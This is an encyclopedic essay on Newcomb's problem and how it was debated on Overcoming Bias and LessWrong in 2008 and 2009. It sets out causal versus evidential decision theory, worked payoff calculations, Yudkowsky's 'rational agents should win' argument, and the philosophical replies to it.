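# Newcomb's problem on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2008 to 2009

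## Newcomb's problem and the two sites that debated it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A person faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds a small sum, and the second holds either a fortune or nothing. Before the choice, a highly reliable predictor put the fortune in the second box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. The physicist William Newcomb thought up the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers had been arguing over it for almost forty years when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about it on the group blog Overcoming Bias in January 2008. Over the next two years, writers there and on its successor, the forum LessWrong, made it central to their debates about what rationality is and how an artificial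 agent should decide.

### The game and its payoffs

In Yudkowsky's post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy, and the forums kept the name. Omega picks a human being, sets down two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take box B alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that the person would take both. Omega has been right on all 100 occasions that anyone has observed. Nobody can come back for box A later, because it vanishes in a puff of smoke if the player leaves it. Taking only box B is one-boxing and taking both is two-boxing, so there are four possible results:

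| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The player cares only about getting as much money as possible. In Nozick's version, box B also stays empty if the predictor foresees that the player will let a random event decide.

### The case for taking both boxes

Omega has gone, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if the million is in box B, and $1,000 against nothing if box B is empty. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under the principle of dominance, you should choose the dominating act, which here is two-boxing.

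Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) makes the point more vivid by giving the boxes glass backs and seating your wife on the other side of the table. She can see what is in the boxes, and you know which choice she is hoping for. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a variant in which a friend who helped fill the boxes will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full, so you can follow her advice without looking at the signal. Schwarz adds that you can follow it even if she doesn't exist.

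A committed two-boxer fully expects to find box B empty and go home with $1,000, but he still thinks that taking both boxes is the best he can do. Many readers of *Scientific American* mistook two-boxing for a plan to outwit the predictor when the magazine's columnist Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in the 1970s. Nozick, who went through their letters for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), answered that this reading was too simple.

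### The case for taking one

The other argument starts from the predictor's record. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability p whichever act you choose, and that money is worth to you just what it amounts to. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000.

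One-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected value when p × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. Above an accuracy of 50.05%, one-boxing has the higher expected value, and the gap widens quickly as accuracy rises. At 99%, by Slate's calculation, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the same threshold and saw nothing left to discuss.

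The 50.05% threshold assumes that Omega is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Slate pointed out that more than 70% of the letter-writers who picked a side were one-boxers, so an ordinary person could have beaten 70% accuracy by predicting "one box" for everybody. But such a predictor fills box B every time, and the two-boxer collects $1,001,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing comes out ahead only if the million is more likely to be there when you one-box than when you two-box, by more than $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor equally accurate about both kinds of player meets that condition when its accuracy exceeds 50.05%. A predictor that says the same thing about everyone can't meet it, because the million is then equally likely to be there whichever you choose.

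The required accuracy also depends on the sum in box A, and rises to 95% if that sum is $900,000. By the 1990s Nozick had come to think that both arguments deserve some weight, partly because of how people respond to such changes. Resolute two-boxers switch to one box if box A holds only $1, and nearly all one-boxers switch to two if it holds $900,000, which suggested to him that nobody fully trusts either argument.

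The lecture notes *Newcomb's problem* give another argument for one-boxing. A spectator betting on how players fare would be right to bet that you will do better if you take one box. You have the same evidence as the spectator, so, the argument goes, you should believe the same about yourself. The two-boxer can agree with the spectator's bet but reply that it depends on what your choice indicates, while your decision should depend on what your choice causes.

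### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers built two general theories around that distinction. Both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Both weight each outcome by a probability that depends on the act, but they differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory, or EDT, uses ordinary conditional probability: how likely is this state of the world, given the news that I do A? Causal decision theory, or CDT, asks how likely the state would be if I were to do A, holding fixed whatever my act cannot influence. Writing u for utility and adding up over all the possible states S:

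- EDT: value of A = sum of P(S given A) × u(A and S).
- CDT: value of A = sum of P(S if A were done) × u(A and S).

EDT thus picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing. The arithmetic in the last section used EDT. To apply CDT, let m be your confidence that the million is in box B. Your act has no causal effect on the box, so m is the same in both rows. One-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever m is.

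According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, calculating in this second way goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the idea out in print in 1978. The entry calls the two merits an act can have auspiciousness and efficacy, and causal theorists hold that an agent should choose efficacy when the two conflict.

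Their standard exhibit is the smoking lesion. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, which is why smokers get cancer more often. (Tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind in earnest.) You would enjoy smoking. Should you? Schwarz puts numbers on it. Smoking without cancer is worth 1 and abstaining without cancer 0, while smoking with cancer is worth −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. So smoking makes you better off by 1 whether or not you have the gene. Say that the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't. EDT then computes:

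- Smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7.
- Abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

Under EDT, you should give up smoking, a harmless pleasure in this example, to avoid evidence of a gene that you either already have or don't. Most people find this absurd. Under CDT, you should smoke. Causal theorists argue that if it is foolish to abstain from smoking to get good news about your genes, it is just as foolish to turn down $1,000 to get good news about box B.

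Nozick had used a similar case from the start. A man does not know which of two men is his father, and one of them carried a fatal gene that also brings a tendency toward scholarship. The son would prefer to be an academic, but he chooses professional baseball because that would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", but he cautioned that whatever makes this case clear and Newcomb's problem difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. He thought anyone who offers such a parallel should therefore explain why Newcomb's problem is harder.

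Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. The gene is supposed to work by causing a desire to smoke, and you can notice that desire (the "tickle") before you decide. Once you have noticed it, lighting the cigarette gives you no further evidence about the gene. The probability of cancer is then the same whether you smoke or not, so smoking is the better choice under EDT. This reply works for the realistic version of the story, but it helps less if someone stipulates that the act itself carries further evidence.

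CDT has awkward cases too. In one that Gibbard and Harper discussed, a man learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow and must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is an excellent predictor and will be waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. The more the man leans toward Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa, so he can never settle on a city by causal reasoning. According to the LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, the philosopher Andy Egan claimed that one can systematically turn any counterexample to EDT into a counterexample to CDT.

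A one-boxer needs a decision theory that also gives a sensible answer to the smoking lesion problem. Adopting EDT gets you the million, but it also seems to commit you to not smoking. Yudkowsky acknowledged the common complaint that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to come up with, and that the hard part is a coherent mathematical theory which one-boxes "without producing absurd results elsewhere". He said he had worked out such a theory but had no time to write it up, since it would take a small book.

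### The problem among philosophers

Newcomb worked at the Livermore laboratory in California and never published the puzzle himself. Nozick heard of it at a party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, and wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay that made it famous. Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) that Newcomb would just take box B because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer. He had tried the puzzle on friends and students, and reported that "to almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that they divided almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the others were being silly.

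Gardner brought the problem to a much larger public with his July 1973 column. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist. Isaac Asimov wrote in that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, even if it cost him the million.

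Professional opinion moved toward two-boxing, partly because the development of CDT gave two-boxers a worked-out theory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that two-boxing was the "dominant consensus" in modern decision theory, and that on this view Omega merely rewards people with irrational dispositions. The closest thing to a count is the PhilPapers survey, a poll of philosophers from late 2009, whose figures appear in the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013). Among 931 philosophy faculty, 31.4% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 21.3% accepted or leaned toward one, and 47.4% gave some other answer. Specialists in decision theory leaned further toward two boxes. "Consensus" is therefore roughly fair for the specialists but too strong for philosophers in general.

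There were always dissenters. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich defended one-boxing in the 1980s, mainly on the ground that one-boxers do better (the "why ain'cha rich?" argument). Others questioned the problem itself. Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the classic statement of EDT, once said that Newcomb's problem might be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem. Wolpert and Benford later argued that the two sides are describing different games. The one-boxer supposes that the predictor fixes how the prediction depends on the choice and the player then chooses, while the two-boxer supposes that the player can choose independently of a prediction already made. The two suppositions cannot both hold, and the usual wording of the puzzle leaves open which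 one applies, so a player would still need to know which game it is.

The two sides mostly agree that you should precommit to one-boxing if you can do so before Omega examines you. To precommit is to bind yourself in advance to an act that you would otherwise not choose when the time came. Your commitment would be one of the causes of the million being in the box, so making it is rational even under CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who accepts that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but maintains that one-boxing is still irrational when the moment arrives. Whether that position is stable became one of the main disputes of 2008 and 2009.

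### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Slate, an online magazine, had already explained Newcomb's problem to a general audience in 2002. In 2006 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, in a post titled *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He sorted people into one-boxers, two-boxers and "Wittgensteins", who reject the whole set-up as contradictory. He favored taking one box, arguing that a good enough predictor would have to be running a copy of you. The economist Robin Hanson, in one of the 44 responses, saw nothing exotic in the puzzle. He wrote that you are better off opening both boxes at the moment of choice, but that just before the predictor's last look at you, it is better to be the sort of person who will open one. Game theorists call this pattern time-inconsistency. Aaronson replied that Newcomb's problem is strange because it makes those two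 moments identical.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were the principal writers on Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. Its general theme was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his research on AI safety had gone more slowly than he wanted, so he blogged about rationality to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research needed, hoping to find and train other people to do it. He therefore wrote a good deal about the design of minds as well as human error. In the Newcomb post he reminds readers that his field is "self-modifying AI".

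In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of LessWrong, a community blog where members published their own posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong's "About Less Wrong" page is dated 23 February 2009, but the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March. The site may have opened to the public shortly after its first pages appeared. *A Brief History of LessWrong* says that the posts drew a large community of readers and writers interested in human rationality, but does not specify what they knew about decision theory. Some clearly came to it from outside philosophy. In April 2009 Yudkowsky posted *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* to point readers to a dissertation by Marion Ledwig that summarises much of the academic literature. One commenter, citing a background in mathematics, replied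 that the thesis read like "total gibberish".

The main posts of the debate appeared in this order:

- **January 2008:** *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's case for one-boxing, on Overcoming Bias.
- **3 and 4 September 2008:** *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* and *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, both by Yudkowsky, also on Overcoming Bias.
- **19 March 2009:** *Counterfactual Mugging*, by Vladimir Nesov, on LessWrong, as are all the posts that follow.
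- **3 April 2009:** *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, by Yudkowsky.
- **5 April 2009:** *Formalizing Newcomb's*, by the member cousin_it, on how Omega might actually work.
- **April 2009:** *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, in which Yudkowsky says that he holds neither EDT nor CDT in its current sense.
- **20 July 2009:** *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky's list of open difficulties for his own alternative to both theories.
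- **August 2009:** *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, the first sketch of what became updateless decision theory.
- **19 August 2009:** *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky.
- **23 October 2009:** *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

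## The argument that rational agents should win

On 31 January 2008, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that the reasonable choice and the winning choice should always be the same. They differ for a causal theorist who would cultivate a disposition to one-box but still call one-boxing irrational. Yudkowsky had not written up his own theory, but he gave the motives behind it, starting with the slogan "Rational agents should WIN."

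To win, in his sense, is to get what you value, whatever that is. Someone who cares about other people wins by making them happy, and someone who cares about the distant future wins by making it go well. He was writing against the film cliché in which the logical character predictably does worse than the impulsive one, as Spock does next to Captain Kirk. Some two-boxers seemed to him to accept the cliché. They thought that taking both boxes is the reasonable thing to do and that the reasonable thing happens to lose here. Other two-boxers hold that they are doing as well as anyone in their position could, and that Omega has stacked the game against them. They can accept the slogan, so Yudkowsky needed an argument to reach them. It goes roughly like this:

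1. Omega fills box B according to the choice it predicts, and nothing else about the player affects the payout.
2. Players can decide by whatever method they like.
3. So a two-boxer who wishes she had the one-boxer's million is envying nothing except a choice, and that choice was open to her.
4. A rational agent never envies another agent's mere choice.
5. So a method of deciding that takes both boxes, and predictably earns less by it, is not rational, and whoever uses it should drop it.

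### What Omega pays for

Two-boxers complain that Omega favours irrational people. Yudkowsky grants that some beings would reward people for something other than choosing well. He imagines one who pays everybody born with a particular gene, regardless of what they choose, and another who pays only people whose brains run the rule "describe your options in English and choose the last one in alphabetical order". Anyone who picks the same option for a different reason gets nothing. Seeing who gets rich in these games would teach you nothing about good decisions, because neither being pays people just for what they choose.

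Omega pays anyone whom it expects to take only box B, whether they reach that choice through EDT, superstition or a coin flip. The alphabetical chooser, who picks whichever option comes last in alphabetical order, would also do well, because "take only box B" comes after "take both boxes".

This is true of Omega as Yudkowsky describes it, but less so of Nozick's original predictor, whose rule against deciding at random takes account of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky (2010) acknowledges the point in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the paper in which he set out his own theory, and stipulates a predictor that is equally reliable about every method of deciding, including coin tosses.

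If only the choice matters, a player has no reason to stick to any one method of making it. Yudkowsky calls these methods "rituals of cognition" and treats them all as replaceable. The causal theorist objects that taking one box requires believing that your choice affects what is in box B, which is unreasonable once Omega has left. Yudkowsky answers that he needs no such belief, because he can just take the box. That is true, but it doesn't explain why he should. He claimed to have a method, then unpublished, that would supply the reason, but insisted that he shouldn't have to produce it first, arguing that the point is to win and an elegant theory of winning is a side effect.

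Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent should change its methods, if necessary, rather than its aims. He cites the philosopher McGee's argument that an agent must put an upper limit on its utilities or be open to Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) over infinite time. Yudkowsky refuses to set a limit. For any finite N, he would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He thinks giving up that preference for the sake of consistency would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing no longer looks bad.

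He applies the same rule to his own views. Bayesian probability theory and decision theory are his current beliefs about what wins, and he says he would have to give them up if the decisions they led to systematically earned less than those of some alternative.

### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce had already written an answer to "why ain'cha rich?" in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky quotes it at length. In Joyce's version, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in your account if they predicted that you would refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich. Rachel takes it, and Irene asks her why she isn't rich.

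Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew that, so she could reasonably think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks that Rachel should say yes, since being that type would have been better for her. Rachel can say so without agreeing that Irene chose well, because she is wishing for Irene's options.

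On Joyce's view, Irene was lucky in her options but chose the wrong one. Her account held the million, so she could have taken $1,001,000, but she took only $1,000,000. Rachel's options were nothing and $1,000, and she took the $1,000.

Yudkowsky answers with his principle about envy, which he treats as part of what "rational" means. You may envy someone's cheerful temperament, or their genes if Omega pays for genes. Rachel's case is different because the psychologist cared only about what she would choose, and any reasoning that ended in a refusal would have made her rich. He concludes that Rachel envies Irene's choice, and tells her to "just do the act you envy".

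He also warns against insisting that two-boxers are the real winners. If the task were to decide whether to jump off a cliff, it would be strange to complain that people who stay on the cliff have an unfair advantage over people who jump. Someone who makes that kind of complaint has redefined winning, without saying so, as following a favourite method.

He also points out that a two-boxer facing the boxes would, oddly, have reason to search hard for a proof that one-boxing is rational, because if she found one and acted on it, she would expect to get the million. She would be looking for a justification for what she already wishes she could do, whereas people normally reason to find out which option is best.

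As a reply to Joyce, the 2008 argument seems to me to assume what is in dispute. If Rachel had Irene's full account but still chose in her own way, she would end up with $1,001,000, which is more than Irene has. If she made Irene's choice with her own empty account, she would end up with nothing. Refusing the $1,000 is therefore worth envying only if the full account comes with it. Yudkowsky assumes that it does, because the prediction tracks the choice, while Joyce assumes that it doesn't, because the account is already full or empty by the time Rachel chooses. Both could accept the principle about envy and still disagree about whether it applies to her.

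It does expose something awkward in Rachel's speech, though. She treats "I am the type who takes the money" as a fact she has discovered about herself, like her blood group, when she is supposed to be deciding whether to take it. Unlike a gene, which she would have whatever she decided, her type is just how her deliberation turns out. Joyce doesn't need that line, since Rachel also says that one should take the $1,000 whatever type one is. But without it, his reply rests entirely on the dominance argument, which one-boxers have already heard and rejected.

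### Lewis's standoff

Philosophers have found the argument hard to settle for similar reasons. David Lewis, a two-boxer, examined it closely in 1981. It is still the main argument for one-boxing, and Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that it is the only one Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

Lewis begins *Why Ain'cha Rich?* with the two-boxers' retort that they never had a choice about getting a million, since no million was there when they chose. Gibbard and Harper had concluded that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis asks whether one-boxers must accept this too, and whether a predictor could make them predictably poorer for being rational by their own standard, EDT.

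He imagines that the predictor changes sides. From now on the predictor will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT, whichever that turns out to be, and everybody knows it. Let x be your confidence that the million is there if you take one box, and y your confidence that it is there if you take both. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better under EDT exactly when x is greater than y + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

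- If x is less than y + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor therefore rewards it, which makes x close to 1 and y close to 0, contradicting the assumption.
- If x is greater than y + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor rewards that, which makes x close to 0 and y close to 1, again a contradiction.
- If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Both x and y are then 0, and they no longer differ by 0.001.

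EDT favours whatever is good news, and announcing a reward for a choice makes that choice good news, so nobody could carry out the new policy. A two-boxer can know as she chooses that following her theory will make her poorer, whereas a one-boxer could only lose out this way by surprise.

Lewis calls this a standoff rather than a point against his own side, because two-boxers can consistently believe that the one-boxers' money proves nothing even though one-boxers can consistently disagree and think it proves a great deal. This is a problem for using Yudkowsky's slogan to test decision theories. If a theory fails the test when people following it can foresee, as they choose, that the other choice will be the richly rewarded one, EDT passes almost by construction, so a causal theorist has little reason to accept the test as neutral.

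The philosopher Frank Arntzenius later proposed a case in which, he claimed, people who follow EDT predictably do worse. Ahmed and Huw Price replied in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that the example is subtly incoherent.

The disagreement can also be framed as one about which people it is fair to compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Erica takes long-run riches as evidence of rationality, provided that the long run consists of facing the same decision repeatedly and choosing the same way each time. Chloe thinks this is unfair because it compares people who had different opportunities. Rachel makes the same complaint, and to answer it a one-boxer has to say what makes two people's situations the same.

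### When a comparison is fair

Yudkowsky tried to do that in his 2010 paper. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses, including choices she has yet to make. A problem is *action-determined* if the payoff depends only on what she has already done. In Newcomb's problem the payoff depends on the player's choice twice, at seven in the morning, when the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty, and at eight, when she picks up her boxes. It depends on nothing else about her, so the problem is decision-determined. It is not action-determined, because she has not yet acted at seven.

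The definition concerns the rule, and a record of who did well is not enough to establish what the rule is. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. But B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for only a day, and by coincidence only people with the first genotype have taken it. Someone who knows all this and has the second genotype should take B, even though the record favors A.

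His version of the smoking lesion shows why the 2008 post needed this correction. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before they are 50, against 10% of people who don't. The difference is due to a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them want gum. Chewing helps: it cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had advised readers to look at which agents walk away rich and to work out from them what is reasonable. Anyone who applied this advice to gum by counting survivors would wrongly give it up. Under the 2010 definition, comparing survivors doesn't show which choice is rational, because survival depends on the gene as well as the choice.

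Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do better than a causal agent on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, he invents an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff for being the sort of person who makes each choice, then makes the choice with the best payoff. If she fully knows the rule that sets the payoffs, Gloria does at least as well as anyone on every such problem, and she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

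A causal agent has to treat the predictor's reading of her as a fixed background fact, like a gene, and Yudkowsky recognises that Joyce's Rachel sees it this way. So the new vocabulary makes the disagreement precise but does not settle it. A causal theorist can still answer that only action-determined problems are fair. Yudkowsky admits that there is "a scent of justice" in judging people by what they have done and not by what someone else thinks they will do. But he replies that other people do try to predict us, with some success, and treat us accordingly. If their treatment depends on our dispositions even to a degree of 0.0001, he says, CDT gives slightly wrong expected values, and objecting that real life is unfair does not help.

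This is a good reason to take decision-determined problems seriously, and to want to be like Gloria before anyone predicts your choice. But a causal theorist need not agree that Gloria's choice is the right one once the box is full or empty.

Gibbard and Harper had devised a case to show that "why ain'cha rich?" proves too much. The player takes the contents of the opaque box, sees what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million people tested, one in a hundred finds $1 million, and only one in a hundred of those goes on to take the $1,000. The others explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000. EDT, like CDT, recommends taking it, because once you have seen the million your choice brings no further news about it, so followers of EDT also end up predictably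 poor in this case.

Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that they call absurd and would leave the $1,000. In his view, the feeling of absurdity shows only that the choice conflicts with the theory or instincts a person already has. He gives the example of Abby, who has a brain fault that makes her take the first option in alphabetical order whenever she has exactly four. Offered a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", an "eight percent chance of winning $100" and two other lotteries, she takes the eight percent, and any other choice feels ridiculous to her. Abby could never correct the fault by testing whether a new theory's advice felt sensible, but she could correct it by comparing how much money each way of choosing makes. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, proponents of that more recent theory also leave the $1,000 and argue that we should judge a pattern of behaviour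 by how good it is for the agent.

That warning about intuitions is fair, but it applies to both sides. Yudkowsky concedes that he himself often argues from how foolish a choice seems, and he does something very similar in the most memorable passage of the 2008 post.

### The sick daughter and the asteroid

Near the end of the post he changes what is in the boxes. In one version, your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. Box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B might contain one with a 95% chance. In another, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Box A contains a deflector that works 10% of the time, and box B might contain one that always works. He asks whether you would be tempted to make an "unreasonable" choice. If you would wish with all your strength that one-boxing were reasonable, he says, then perhaps you should change your definition of reasonableness.

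None of this affects the formal argument for two-boxing. Assume the two serums work independently and can be given together, and ignore the chance that the girl recovers untreated. If box B is full, taking both boxes gives her a 96% chance of recovery, and taking only box B gives her 95%. If box B is empty, taking both gives her a 20% chance, and taking only box B gives her none. Two-boxing therefore still dominates, as it does in the asteroid case, although there the Earth is safe either way if box B is full.

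The evidential case for one-boxing is a little weaker than it was with money. With $1,000,000 against $1,000, any accuracy above 50.05% was enough, but the better serum is less than five times as effective as the worse one. If p is Omega's accuracy, one-boxing gives the girl a chance of 0.95p, and two-boxing gives her 0.2p + 0.96(1 − p). One-boxing comes out ahead only if p is above about 56%, or about 53% in the asteroid case. So if these cases pull you more strongly toward one box, it must be because of the size of the stakes rather than the odds.

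But the size of the stakes makes no difference under either CDT or EDT, because multiplying every utility by a million leaves the same option best. A two-boxer who would switch for his daughter's sake is therefore not following CDT. In 2010 Yudkowsky said that someone whose answer changes was never a causal agent deep down. In his view, higher stakes make people pay more attention to the outcome and less to their notions of what is rational.

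That may be right, but frightened people also reason badly. Parents of dying children pay for treatments that don't work, and nobody takes this as evidence that the treatments do. Raising the stakes is a good test of whether a two-boxer believes his position, but much weaker evidence about whether the position is true, since a two-boxer who stands firm will say that he wants his daughter to live and is therefore taking every serum within reach.

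Yudkowsky imagined this steadfast two-boxer in the 2010 paper. A black hole is approaching Earth. Box A holds a deflector with a 5% chance of working, and box B is either empty or holds a deflector with a 99% chance of working. A one-boxer begs the causal agent to leave box A. The causal agent agrees that everyone would have been better off if he had changed how he makes decisions beforehand, but says sadly that it is now too late. The one-boxer thinks it is too late only because the causal agent believes it is. Neither can persuade the other, and Yudkowsky grants that the idea that we should not act as if we controlled what we cannot affect still has some appeal.

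He did not claim to have refuted CDT. In the 2008 post, he called his argument "not a knockdown criticism". Even after making a much fuller argument in 2010, he said he could not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational. He claimed only that a causal agent facing a decision-determined problem will wish it were Gloria.

### What "systematized" was meant to fix

The slogan spread as "rationalists should win", and on 3 April 2009 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that he might have to stop using it. Readers had taken it to mean that anyone who called himself a rationalist would gain an invincible spirit and get whatever he wanted without effort or handicap. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* he explained what he had meant by returning to Newcomb's problem, this time with an Omega who had been right 99 times out of 100. He feared that people would keep using the methods they had been taught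 even as they kept losing, and console themselves that they had behaved very reasonably in an unfair universe. He argued that if people you consider irrational are beating you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you think is rational.

The new wording handles cases of luck. Someone who wins the lottery hasn't won systematically, so his win doesn't show that buying the ticket was wise. But the wording doesn't handle the gum-chewers, whose bad results are systematic and predictable. Their case requires the further condition that the results depend only on the choice.

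Some commenters objected that rational agents can only try to win, because they maximise expected payoff and bad luck or bad information can still ruin them. The reply was that people who talk this way end up defending failed plans by saying that the expected performance was great. One commenter suggested the more modest slogan that rationalists should not systematically lose, which is close to what Yudkowsky said he had meant. Another thought that some readers had taken "should" to mean that they were entitled to win.

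Another commenter imagined an Omega who fills box B if and only if you are irrational, and suspected a paradox. Lewis's reasoning about the predictor who changes sides applies here too. If "irrational" means contrary to CDT, this is just Newcomb's problem. If it means "choosing what loses", no such Omega can exist, because rewarding a choice would make it the winning one.

The community kept the idea in roughly its corrected form. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality is systematized winning* describes the rational procedure as whatever works, and describes it as irrational to hold on to a cherished method that systematically gives worse results than an alternative. Yudkowsky was still clarifying the idea in December 2023, when he wrote that he should have used more technical language and that how much you are winning limits how much rationality you can claim to have shown.

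### Whether "winning" can select a theory

The wiki's definition requires you to be able to tell which method gives better results. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that the idea fails at this point. Both work on AI safety, and they often heard people say that one can choose between CDT, EDT and their newer rivals by picking whichever gets the most utility. They reply that "winning" gives very little guidance until it is defined, and they examine four possible meanings.

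Winning could mean avoiding dominated strategies, in the broad sense of plans you are certain are worse for you than some alternative. Almost everyone agrees that you should avoid them. But Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that many ways of forming beliefs and making decisions pass this test, including some that don't use precise probabilities. The test doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. The two-boxer is certain that one-boxing would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking both boxes. If Omega never errs, the one-boxer is equally certain that two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get $1 million.

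Winning could mean doing well in the long run, for example by trying several strategies and continuing to use those that have worked best. Mathematical guarantees exist for this, but only if you can see the results and try again as often as you like. Clifton and DiGiovanni focus mainly on decisions about the far future, where you can do neither.

"Winning" could also mean using what has worked in the past. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it succeed is still at work, so you need a view about the underlying mechanism before you can learn anything from the record. Yudkowsky's vaccine example illustrates the same point. The one-boxer and the two-boxer both accept Omega's record of a hundred correct predictions, but they disagree about what it implies for a player whose box Omega has already filled or left empty.

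Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when its advice matches their sense of what one ought to do. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that winning in this sense no longer measures performance. The same objection could be made to the daughter and asteroid examples if someone used them as evidence that one-boxing wins.

They conclude that at some point we have to rely on principles we accept because they seem right on reflection, not because they have proved profitable. Most of their examples are principles about belief, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

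The replies on LessWrong dealt more with whom the essay was arguing against than with its argument. One reader could not tell who that was. Another knew of nobody, on the forum or in academic decision theory, who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell you what to do, and complained that the essay quoted too few people making that claim. DiGiovanni answered that they had met many claims about winning that nobody had made precise, and so had gone through what such claims might mean. He wrote that you can't choose a decision theory by asking which one performs best, because the whole question is what it means to perform systematically better under uncertainty.

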